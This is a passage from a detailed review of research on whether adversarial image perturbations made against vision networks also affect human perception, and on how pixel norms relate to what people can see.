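The effect on the held-out networks was far larger. Replacing flipped perturbations with upright ones raised their error rates by 72 to 89 percentage points, depending on the network and the group. People and the held-out networks faced the same kind of perturbation with the same size limit, and it was designed without gradients from either. This comparison is therefore much fairer than comparing the 32 levels used on people with the one-level attack on CLIP. It still favours people in one way, because each held-out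 network had the same architecture as a member of the ensemble, which made it an easier target than a brain. But people were also at a disadvantage because they saw each picture for only a moment.

These are again results at a single budget, so they don't give a ratio of budgets.

Individual pictures could have a much stronger effect than the average. In the slides *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) show a dog that all seven viewers took for a cat when the picture had an upright perturbation. Two of seven made that mistake with the unaltered picture, and one of six did with the flipped perturbation. They also show a spider that four of six people called a snake after a brief display, while none of thirteen did when they could take their time. These cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because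 each picture had few viewers and was picked for illustration. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that people are much more robust than networks even under time pressure.

### Did the perturbation hide the evidence?

The flipped control has a weakness that grows with the budget. An upright perturbation follows the picture's outlines, so it may erase details that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the edge of an ear. The flipped version puts the same changes where they may do less harm. People could then make more errors with the upright perturbation even if it contained nothing dog-like.

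Veerabadran and colleagues raise this worry about the 32-level experiment and describe a follow-up in which 50 online participants sorted cats and dogs with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Extra time can't restore a detail that the perturbation has erased, so they accept that some of the original effect may come from hidden evidence. The result doesn't prove this, because dog-like features in the perturbation could also mislead someone with unlimited time. The choice of 32 levels assumed that an unhurried person still sees the original class, which was true for most answers but not all.

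The false condition is the better evidence that the perturbations carried some information about their target, because hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". But that condition used 40 levels and different pictures, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 4-to-9-point effect came from added evidence and how much from erased evidence.

Elsayed and colleagues looked through their pictures and noticed that the attack had broken up some edges, strengthened others, altered textures, and made use of dark areas, where a small change can be easier to see. Breaking up an edge removes evidence for the true class, while a new edge or texture can add evidence for another, and both effects probably played a part. These observations were informal, and the researchers ran no experiment to find out which kind of change mattered.

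### Could the budget have been smaller?

The study limited perturbations to 32 levels in the task where the right answer was available to people and 40 levels in the task where it wasn't. Because the tasks differed, the study can't show how the effect changes with perturbation size.

In an informal test described in the preprint, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed one picture of a cat toward "dog" at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 levels, and judged that it already looked somewhat more like a dog at 8. They had chosen a cat that resembled a dog so that subtle effects would be easier to see. The picture stayed convincing even during long viewing, which they say was not typical. They didn't use it in the experiment, and they collected no answers from subjects about it at any of these sizes.

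They varied the rest of the design on the same cat. Perturbations designed on fewer networks looked less like a dog, and so did one designed without the retinal layer. The researchers guessed from this that the ensemble and the retinal blur were both important for affecting people, but that the budget "could be made smaller". Veerabadran and colleagues cast doubt on the guess about the blur, since they could detect no reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it. Their result at 2 levels supports the guess about the budget, although they obtained it with a different task and unlimited viewing time. Nobody has established how far the budget could have fallen in the original task, which showed single pictures for 63 milliseconds.

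## Do perturbations as small as those used on machines affect people at all?

Perturbations this small do affect people, but only slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues tested people at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, which include the benchmark budgets of 4 and 8 and the 16 levels common in transfer attacks. They also removed the time pressure of the 32-level experiment by keeping both versions of a photograph on the screen, side by side, until the participant chose the one that looked more like a given class.

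The team designed the perturbations on six ImageNet networks, so these were again transfer attacks. Participants viewed the images online, on screens of different sizes and from different distances, so a perturbation that relied on exact pixel positions might have lost its effect. The team therefore required the perturbations to work on average when the image was randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk to as little as half size, and shifted by up to a quarter of its width.

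### Why a comparison reveals what naming hides

A toy calculation shows how much more a small perturbation affects a comparison than a naming task. Suppose a viewer looks at a photograph of an omelette. Their impression of how much more it resembles an omelette than a cat varies randomly between looks, but on average it is 3 standard deviations on the omelette side. The viewer will then say "cat" about 1.35 times in a thousand. A perturbation that moves the average by 0.05 standard deviations towards "cat" raises this to 1.59 times in a thousand. That is one extra error in roughly 4,000 looks, too small a difference for any experiment of realistic size to detect.

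Suppose the viewer instead compares two versions side by side that differ by the same 0.05, with the same random variation. Both contain the same omelette, so it doesn't favor either version, and the viewer picks the more cat-like one 52% of the time. The perturbation is no stronger than before, but its effect on the answers is about eighty times as large, so a few thousand answers are enough to detect it.

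Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. If participants had been given the "cannot tell" button that Borji recommends, many would have pressed it, which would probably have hidden the effect at 2 levels.

### Three versions of the comparison

Experiment 2 started from a picture of the class that participants were asked about. The team perturbed one copy of a cat photograph to make the networks more confident that it showed a cat, and another copy to make them less confident. It is at least natural to ask which copy looks more like a cat. But a perturbation could make the cat easier to recognise just by sharpening the photograph, or harder to recognise by blurring it, without containing anything specific to cats.

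In Experiment 3, the photograph showed something other than the class in the question. One copy was perturbed toward that class, and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right, so the two perturbations had equal norms. Mirroring is a stricter control than the upside-down flip in the 32-level experiment, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. It doesn't make the two perturbations equally visible, though, and people unsure of the answer might pick the picture that looks more distorted. A separate test found that the unmirrored version looked more distorted, but according to Veerabadran and colleagues, further analysis showed that this didn't explain the choices.

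Experiment 4 deals with that problem more directly. The team perturbed one copy toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and asked about cats in some blocks of trials and about trucks in others. A participant who always preferred the more distorted copy would pick the same one under both questions, which would match the perturbation for only one of them and average 50%. Any consistent bias must therefore depend on the question. One drawback is that the question is odd, since neither omelette looks anything like a cat, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways. That should mostly have added noise and pulled the results toward 50%, so this flaw is less worrying than the other two.

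Each participant completed 104 trials. Eight of these had an obvious answer, such as an ordinary dog beside an ordinary cat, and the task ended early for anyone who got one of them wrong, or two in Experiment 4. About 100 people took part for each class or pair of classes.

| Experiment | Participants | Bias averaged over all four budgets (95% confidence interval) | Cohen's d at 2 levels | p at 2 levels |
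|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: more or less like its own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 3: perturbation or its mirror image | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 | < 0.001 |
| 4: toward one class or another | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The bias grew with the perturbation budget in all three experiments. Averaged over budgets, it was above chance for each of the four classes or pairs in each experiment, though it was stronger for some than for others.

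A Cohen's d of about 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, but here it is a poor measure of the perturbation's strength. A bias of 2 points with a d of 0.18 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the 96 ordinary trials were spread evenly over the four budgets, each person answered only 24 at 2 levels, and guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Most of the spread is therefore due to chance, and d would have been larger if each person had answered more questions. Together, the 389 people gave about 9,300 answers at 2 levels, so chance alone would typically move the overall percentage by only half a point.

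Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. In Experiment 4, the bias followed a roughly normal distribution across pictures, so the average didn't come from a few unusual pictures. They also did not find that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture in a plain sky. Pairs that had a stronger effect on a network outside the ensemble tended to have a stronger effect on people too, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.29. These correlations appear to pool all four budgets, and a larger budget strengthens the effect on both people and networks, which may explain part of the correlation.

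In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, showed a live audience a pair of images with 2-level perturbations. About 50% more hands went up for the image perturbed toward "cat" than for the one perturbed toward "truck", a split of roughly 60 to 40. This effect is much larger than the 2 to 3 points the same talk gives for the experiment, but the demonstration used a single pair, and audience members could see one another's hands.

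### What 52% against 85.3% means

The 52% score for people at 2 levels comes from Experiment 4. If a person picked up a hint of the right class on some trials and guessed on the rest, a score of 52% would correspond to a hint on 4 trials in 100, because guessing on the other 96 would give about 48 correct answers. By the same calculation, the comparison network's 85.3% would correspond to a hint on about 71 trials in 100, some 18 times as many.

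Since the network also faced a two-way choice and a transfer attack, neither the task nor the attacker's access to gradients explains the gap. Inattention can explain only a little of it. If people ignore the pictures on a share g of trials and guess, their observed score is

0.5 · g + p · (1 − g)

where p is their score when they are paying attention. If g were 20%, an observed 52% would mean a true score of 52.5%. For the true score to be 85.3%, people would have to ignore the pictures on 94% of trials, and almost nobody who did that would pass the trials with obvious answers. Veerabadran and colleagues call inattention a minor factor. They put more weight on differences in how people and networks see: people learn from richer experience, use vision for more than classification, perceive scenes in three dimensions, and have brains full of feedback connections.

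Larger budgets narrowed the gap, but even at 16 levels people must have fallen well short of what the network did at 2. If each budget had the same number of trials, an average bias of 5 to 7 points in Experiment 4 means that people followed the perturbation on roughly 56% to 59% of trials across the three larger budgets. The score at 16 levels alone could have been higher, but hardly above 72%, even if all the improvement came between 8 and 16 levels.

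Since people rarely misnamed single pictures even at 16 levels, the bias matters mainly when people have no other reason to prefer one of two options. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on individuals can still be reliable across a large population, for instance if someone altered a politician's photograph to look more trustworthy. But they tested only object classes such as cats and trucks, and in real life people seldom choose between two options that are otherwise identical.

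### Which networks make the more persuasive perturbations?

If people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, perturbations designed on a network that processes images more as people do should work better on people. Experiment 5 compared two types of network. A convolutional network, whose design was inspired by the visual system, scans a picture with small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels. A self-attention network, which comes from language processing, cuts the picture into patches and relates each patch directly to all the others. The team trained a classifier of each type on the same pictures, and the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

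The team first repeated Experiment 4 with convolutional and self-attention perturbations separately. People followed the convolutional ones on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5%. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

Experiment 5 compared the two types of perturbation directly. Its 396 participants saw two copies of a photograph, both perturbed by 16 levels toward the same class, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version on about 60% to 63% of trials. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the photograph's existing outlines, and participants were slightly more likely to choose the copy with stronger edges. Separate tests showed that the self-attention classifier also relied more on shape than the convolutional one.

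This fits the idea that people respond to shape-like structure in a perturbation. But Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard of Experiment 4, because both copies were perturbed toward the same class and the question never switched to another class. The team ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but a participant who liked crisper outlines in general would have shown the same preference.

### Can a forced choice create agreement that isn't there?

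All these results come from people who had to answer even if they saw nothing, and psychologists had already argued about what such answers prove. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled networks and mostly asked them to guess the network's label. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects with high confidence. In the first of eight experiments, people picked the network's label for a pattern 74% of the time when the alternative was a random label from another pattern.

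Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the network at above-chance rates when choosing from 48 labels at once. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the result as an average and found that people had picked the network's label for only about 10% of the patterns, against 2% by chance. The 88% included everyone who agreed with the network on at least 2 of the 48 patterns, plus half of those who agreed on exactly one. By that method, 45% of people guessing at random would also have counted as agreeing with the network.

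The two-way results held up better. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) counts a person as agreeing only if their score is too high to be plausibly due to chance. This lowers the share of people who agreed in the first experiment from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of patterns with agreement from 94% to 85.4%.

Firestone, who reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, replied that if 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if the average loss is small. Zhou and Firestone had wanted to refute an earlier claim that such patterns were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and a small but widespread effect was enough to do that. In their published response, Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the two measures answer different questions, but maintained that Zhou and Firestone had also drawn stronger conclusions about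 how similar people and networks are. The 52% result could be misread in the same way, because its reliability is good evidence that people are sensitive to 2-level perturbations but not that they are very sensitive.

The more serious criticism was that people's agreement with the network depended on the answers they could choose from. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve that a network labelled a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues gave people four options, "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit an orange curve. Across ten patterns with similarly matched options, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With randomly chosen alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was over 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available. People seem to have used colour or curvature to rule out options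 that clearly didn't fit, which requires much less than recognising a volcano.

Firestone objected that the researchers had picked the rival labels because they looked right to a human eye, so other humans would naturally find them tempting. That is a good reason not to treat 28.5% as a typical level of agreement. But it doesn't make the higher figures valid, because a score that depends so heavily on the alternative labels can't measure how well people recognise the network's class.

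Asking people to describe freely what they perceive can, by contrast, underestimate how much they perceive. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used voice commands distorted so that speech-recognition software still recognized them but people reportedly heard only noise. In an earlier study, nobody had correctly written down the hidden words. But when Lepori and Firestone played each clip forwards and backwards and asked which version contained English, people were right 70.6% of the time. When the clips contained sums, people picked the correct answer from two options 64.6% of the time. Listeners had clearly perceived more than they could report. So if people can't describe a hidden signal, that is weak evidence that they perceive nothing, just as naming a perturbed picture correctly is weak evidence that the perturbation had no effect on them.

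Forced-choice tests do not always find that people agree with machines. When Dujmović and colleagues generated their own patterns resembling television static and asked people which of three best matched a given class, they scored at chance. Reznik and colleagues showed 60 people 1,008 artificial images, each designed so that two robust networks confidently gave different answers, and had people choose between those answers. Individual networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two networks matched each human answer. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

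Most of the criticism of Zhou and Firestone doesn't apply to the 2-level result. Veerabadran and colleagues report the average rate of choices, so they don't inflate the effect by counting people who were barely above chance. Their participants chose between two copies of one photograph, so there was no unsuitable label to rule out. They also tested much smaller changes than Zhou and Firestone, who used visible patterns. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice, because the eye may be unable to resolve such small changes. The panda picture was changed by one level, so the 2-level results don't show whether they were right about it, but they do show that the eye can pick up some information from changes nearly that small.

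Part of the criticism still applies, because every pair in Experiment 4 set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A participant who detected only a trace of fur, or of curved rather than straight outlines, could have answered in line with the perturbation without sensing anything specific to cats. Perturbing one copy toward "cat" and the other toward "dog" would be a harder test, just as "table lamp" is a harder alternative to "volcano" than a random label is.

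## Does the same norm mean the same thing to an eye and a network?

The experiments on people described so far limited perturbations in levels, but *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used L2 norms of up to 30. Whether 30 is larger or smaller than 32 levels depends on how many numbers the image contains. Even after conversion, two perturbations of equal norm can look very different to a person, because a pixel norm measures changes in the stored numbers, while a person sees light from a screen.

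### Converting one norm into the other

Suppose a picture holds n numbers and none of them changes by more than ε. Each squared change is then at most ε², so the sum of all n squared changes is at most nε². Taking the square root gives

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ √(n · ε²) = ε · √n

The two sides are equal when every number changes by exactly ε. √n is about 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers.

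| Budget per colour value (levels) | Largest L2 norm, CIFAR-10 picture | Largest L2 norm, 224 by 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 7.0 | 48.7 |

A budget of 8 levels per value allows an L2 norm seven times as large on a 224 by 224 picture as on a CIFAR-10 picture. An L2 norm of 6 amounts to about 28 levels per value on the CIFAR-10 picture but only 4 on the larger one.

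If a perturbation with an L2 norm of 30 is spread evenly over the larger picture, each value changes by 30/388 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 20 levels. This is between the 16 levels common in transfer attacks and the 32 levels of the first experiment on people. But an L2 limit doesn't require the attacker to spread the change evenly. Turning a block of about 17 by 17 pixels from black to white also has an L2 norm of roughly 30, and its infinity norm is 255 levels.

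### From stored numbers to light

A network receives the stored numbers, so a change from 28 to 32 is as large at its input as a change from 218 to 222. A screen turns the same numbers into light, but not in proportion. *Optimisation and Assessment of Three Modern Touch Screen Tablet Computers* describes luminance (the amount of light a surface gives off) as a power function of the signal, with an exponent called gamma. On ordinary screens gamma is about 2.2.

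What makes a pattern visible is mainly its contrast, which vision scientists often define as

(Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

where Lmax and Lmin are the highest and lowest luminance in the pattern. Take stripes that alternate between 2 levels above and 2 levels below mid-grey, so between 130 and 126. The brighter stripes give off (130/126)^2.2, or 1.071 times, as much light as the darker ones, and the contrast is 0.071/2.071, about 3.4%. With changes of 32 levels, the stripes alternate between 160 and 96, the ratio of luminances is 3.08, and the contrast is about 51%.

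In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, a study of an eye disease, Majander, João and colleagues (2017) measured how much contrast a reference group of 15 people with normal vision needed to see a striped patch. The patch appeared for about half a second on an evenly grey screen. The observers saw stripes best at about 2.2 light-dark pairs per degree of visual angle (one degree is roughly the width of a fingernail at arm's length), where they needed a contrast of about 0.65%. The 2-level stripes have five times this contrast, and the 32-level stripes have nearly eighty times.

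Even stripes that differ from mid-grey by a single level have a contrast of 1.7%, which is well above the threshold. *Light Scattering by Vitreous of Humans With Vision Degrading Myodesopsia From Floaters* reports that normal contrast sensitivity is usually finer than the 256 brightness steps of a screen, so the eye-test software mixes neighbouring pixels to produce shades in between. People can therefore see changes of one or two levels under good conditions. If they overlook a 2-level perturbation in a photograph, the reason must be its pattern or its surroundings.

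The same 2 levels also produce different contrasts in different parts of a photograph. Stripes of plus and minus 2 levels have a contrast of about 15% around a dark value of 30, but only about 2% around a bright value of 220. The true difference is smaller, because screens reflect room light and the eye is less sensitive to contrast in dim areas. The difference is still consistent with the observation by Elsayed and colleagues that their attack made use of dark regions.

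### Fine patterns, large pictures and busy backgrounds

How much contrast a person needs to see a pattern depends heavily on how fine the pattern is. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* describes sensitivity plotted against fineness as roughly an upside-down U, so people see medium-width stripes best and need more contrast to see very broad or very fine ones. Much of a typical perturbation is fine, and how fine it looks depends on the picture's size on the screen.

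A calculation with random noise illustrates how much the displayed size of a picture matters. Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures about 6 degrees wide. At that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 37 pixels per degree, and the finest stripes it can show have about 19 light-dark pairs per degree. If every pixel goes up or down by 2 levels at random, only about 5% of the pattern's power (its squared contrast) lies below 4.7 pairs per degree, where people see well. Enlarging the picture to 14.2 degrees, the width that Elsayed and colleagues used, raises this share to about 27% without changing the file or any of its norms. An adversarial perturbation may contain more coarse structure than random noise, but picture size affects it in the same way.

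Enlarging a picture also moves its edges further from the centre of gaze, where vision is blurrier. Elsayed and colleagues imitated this blur with their retinal layer. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one formula that predicts sensitivity to a pattern from its fineness, flicker, brightness, colour, size and distance from the centre of gaze. The formula's typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in contrast, which is about as large as the differences between observers in several of the studies. It applies to simple patterns on uniform backgrounds, but photographs are rarely uniform.

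A busy background makes a faint pattern harder to see, an effect called masking. *Learning to Observe* (2019) notes that people spot noise much more easily on a textureless background than on a textured one. The same perturbation can be obvious in a clear sky and invisible in grass. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise earlier experiments in which the detection threshold was proportional to the product of the background's luminance, contrast and similarity to the target. Doubling the contrast alone would double the smallest change a person can detect.

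Detection thresholds also depend on whether viewers know where to look. The observers in *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* had to search a whole photograph for a target, and their thresholds were about ten times as high as in an earlier study that always put the target in the same place. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the search accounts for only part of the difference. As a rough illustration, a tenfold increase would raise the 0.65% threshold to 6.5%, or about 4 levels at mid-grey.

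Some networks somewhat resemble people in this respect. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compared human thresholds with the responses of large general-purpose vision networks. In two of them, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, responses rose with background contrast at roughly the rate seen in people. The networks matched people less well on faint patterns against plain backgrounds, perhaps because such patterns are rare in training photographs. But these tests used simple patterns that weren't designed to fool a network. OpenCLIP networks belong to the same family as the CLIP network that collapsed at one level, so human-like masking evidently doesn't protect a network from attack.

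### Testing norms on people

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether perturbations of equal norm affect people equally. They had 399 people sort small pictures into ten classes. Some people saw unaltered pictures, others saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and the rest saw pictures altered to fool both the network and people. The two kinds of alteration were about the same size. In the test with handwritten digits, the team measured size by the number of changed pixels, and one member made by hand the changes meant to fool people.

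For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the researchers used the same attack for both kinds of alteration but guided it with structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures region by region. They aimed for a high score to keep the altered picture looking like the original and a low score to make it look different.

| Size of the change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool only the network | Accuracy, altered to fool people too |
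|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 5% of the pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity norm of about 26 levels (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, a person's accuracy depended far more on the pattern of the change than on its size. The digit result is the most dramatic but the least surprising, since a short pen stroke can turn one digit into another, and people who read the new digit were arguably right. The CIFAR-10 results are more relevant to attacks on photographs, but their budgets were large. Both allow average changes of more than 25 levels, over three times the benchmark budget of 8. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that changes within a smaller budget might not have fooled people.

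They also point to changes with a large norm that people hardly notice. Slightly shifting and rotating a CIFAR-10 picture gave an L2 norm of at least 15.8, equivalent to 73 levels per value, yet the picture looked much the same. A small norm between two pictures is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and had them use the arrow keys to adjust the strength of a perturbation until it was just noticeable. The team tested ten patterns on each photograph, including two attacks on a network. It recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

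One comparison rules out a whole family of norms at once. A p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of all changes raised to the power p, so the L2 norm is the case p = 2, and the infinity norm is the limit as p grows. If s numbers each change by a levels and the rest stay the same, the p-norm is

(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

If a p-norm measured how noticeable a change is, changing the same number of values by the same amount would be equally noticeable anywhere in the image, whatever the value of p. Sen's team changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. People noticed the change at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes. The difference was statistically significant (p-value < 0.0001), so no p-norm can predict both results.

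Participants noticed an adversarial perturbation of the macaw photograph, made by projected gradient descent, at a median L2 norm of about 4.1, or 2 levels per value. They noticed a loss of contrast, made by moving every value toward mid-grey, only at an L2 norm of about 17.3, or 8.5 levels. They were about four times as sensitive to the adversarial pattern, although this comparison comes from one photograph.

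The later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, shows that a fixed limit of 8 levels can allow a perturbation that people see and forbid one that they miss. People noticed a fast gradient sign perturbation of the panda at 4 levels, well within the limit. But they didn't notice a change to a small rectangle in the cat photograph until it reached 35 levels, although a network classified the cat as a lynx at 20.

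For each measure, Sen and colleagues also divided the largest just-noticeable change by the smallest. A measure that matched human perception would give a ratio of 1. The infinity norm gave about 14, the L2 norm 90 to 143, and SSIM more than 10,000. These ratios exaggerate the problem for ordinary attacks, because one of the patterns changed only a single red value, which about half the participants never noticed. When the team instead compared the spread of all the just-noticeable changes, the 3-norm fitted best but still left a lot of variation.

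### Why two studies disagree about 8 levels

The studies cited at the start used different tasks and attacks, which may explain why their detection rates differ so much. Redgrave and Czajka reported a rate of over 80% at 8 levels, while *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reported 27.4% at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

Redgrave and Czajka showed each bird photograph in five versions, so participants could compare a picture with other versions they remembered. Participants had also seen examples at 1 and 8 levels beforehand, and 40 of the 50 pictures in the test were altered. Anyone who realised that most pictures were altered would have been more willing to call a picture altered. In the 2026 study, half of the 50 pictures were altered, and viewers were cautious about calling a picture altered. They correctly judged 93.1% of the unaltered pictures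 to be unaltered in the 8-level test and 98% in the 16-level test.

Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, can correct for this caution. It assumes that a viewer's impressions of how altered pictures look follow a bell curve, and that the viewer answers "altered" when an impression exceeds some cut-off. The results imply that impressions of altered and unaltered pictures were 0.9 standard deviations apart at 8 levels and 1.9 at 16. A viewer who put the cut-off halfway between them would flag about 67% of altered pictures at 8 levels and 82% at 16. Caution could therefore account for much of the disagreement, although this calculation treats the averages as if they came from a single viewer.

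The attacks probably account for some of the rest. The bird perturbations came from attacks on bird classifiers, and bird photographs often have smooth, blurred backgrounds that hide little of a perturbation. M-Attack-V2, the attack in the 2026 study, uses several networks at once to match random crops of a picture to the content of another picture. It also doesn't use its whole budget, since the reported L2 figures, which appear to be averages per value, imply a root mean square of about 6.4 levels when the limit is 8.

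The same figures help explain why people in that study's second test picked some attacks much more often than others, even though every attack was limited to 16 levels.

| Attack | Root mean square change (levels) | Share of its pictures picked as altered |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 9.4 | 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.6 | 54% |

The two attacks that people picked least also made the smallest average changes, so the L2 norm explains some of the difference in visibility that the infinity norm does not. But AnyAttack was much more visible than SSA-CWA despite its slightly smaller average change, which suggests that the pattern of the changes also matters a lot.

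Removing the norm limit doesn't make attacks invisible either. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks without pixel limits, three that alter colours and three that use image generators. Ratings from 346 people showed that none of the six produced imperceptible changes.

### Looking for a common yardstick

Instead of using a pixel norm, researchers could express a perturbation as a multiple of its own detection threshold. The fast gradient sign perturbation of the panda became noticeable at 4 levels, so the one-level change in the famous panda picture would be about a quarter of the threshold. This measure accounts for the pattern, picture and screen, but it works only for people, because a network has no equivalent moment of noticing. Researchers would also have to measure a new threshold for every kind of perturbation. Participants in the panda test could switch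 between versions, which makes small changes easier to see than in a single picture.

Gaziv and colleagues based their limit of 30 on how much random noise people tolerate. In the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, they report that people sorting pictures into nine classes made errors on 11.6% of unaltered pictures and 13.4% of pictures with noise up to an L2 norm of 30. The standard errors were 2.6 and 3.0 points, so the true increase could be zero or several points. Either way, people can still recognise most pictures with this much noise.

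That result is only weak evidence about the worst perturbation of the same size. Even the linear classifier described earlier would look extremely robust if it were tested only with random noise. The researchers treated human stability below 30 as an assumption to test, and their experiments with designed perturbations contradicted it.

The same supplement gives a median L2 distance of about 132 between pictures in its collection, equivalent to 87 levels per value. A perturbation of 30 is therefore less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. But distance alone doesn't determine what people recognise. If photographs scatter evenly around an average picture, the typical distance from a photograph to that average is 132/√2, or about 93. Fading a photograph a third of the way toward the average would then be a perturbation of about 31, and people would still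 have little trouble recognising it.

A learned perceptual distance compares a network's internal responses to two pictures rather than their pixels. It can respond to edges and textures, which pixel norms treat like any other change. But Sen's team found that a distance computed from the last internal layer of Inception V3, a standard ImageNet network, matched human perception poorly. On the macaw, the just-noticeable distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the projected gradient descent attack, which the team had designed on that same network. An attack succeeds by changing a network's responses a lot while changing the pixels only a little, so a distance computed from those responses will be large even when people can barely see the attack.

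A distance built from a different network, or fitted to human judgements, might avoid the worst of this circularity, but Fazlija and colleagues caution that automated measures of image quality predict human perception poorly. Until a better measure exists, the fairest comparison is to show people and networks the same perturbed pictures with the same choice of answers, and vary the size limit for one kind of attack. The norm then only has to rank similar perturbations by strength, which it does far better than it compares unrelated patterns.

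## Do perturbations designed on robust networks fool people?

Perturbations designed on robust networks change what people report seeing, at budgets where perturbations designed on standard networks have almost no effect. Gaziv and colleagues showed people and networks the same perturbed photographs, had both choose from the same nine answers, and varied the L2 budget from 0.1 to 50. At a budget of 30, which is about 20 levels per colour value if spread evenly, roughly 90% of people's answers did not name the original class when the perturbation was designed on a robust network.

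### The nine-way naming test

The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The perturbations were designed on four ResNet-50 networks. One was a standard network, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. This training budget limits the size of the perturbations used during training, and is separate from the budget for the pictures that people saw.

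The team used projected gradient descent, with up to 2,000 steps for the largest budgets. They ran an untargeted attack and a targeted one, which could produce eight versions of each photograph, one for each of the other classes.

The team recruited 119 people online. On each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen instead of a backward mask. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in a ring, in a new order each time, and people had unlimited time to choose. They got feedback only on unperturbed pictures, so they couldn't learn from it how to handle the perturbed ones.

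Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The team used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for this. The correction is small. At the average rate of random answers, 4.9%, it raises an observed 57.6% to 60%.

A disruption rate of 90% might mean only that the perturbations made the animals unrecognisable, since a person who recognised nothing and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original class 89% of the time. Random noise with the same L2 norm barely raised the error rate, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a designed perturbation could obscure an animal far more efficiently than noise does.

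The targeted version shows that erasure can't be the whole explanation. At a budget of 30, people chose the attack's target class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't see the target animal, they must have seen it on about 55% of trials.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried a cruder way to suggest a new class: blending the photograph with a random photograph of the target class until the change reached the budget. Blending had no measurable effect at any budget up to 30. That isn't surprising, since two photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130, so a budget of 30 allows a blend with only about 23% of the second photograph. The attack was much more effective at the same budget because it could use the entire change to make the network classify the image as the target.

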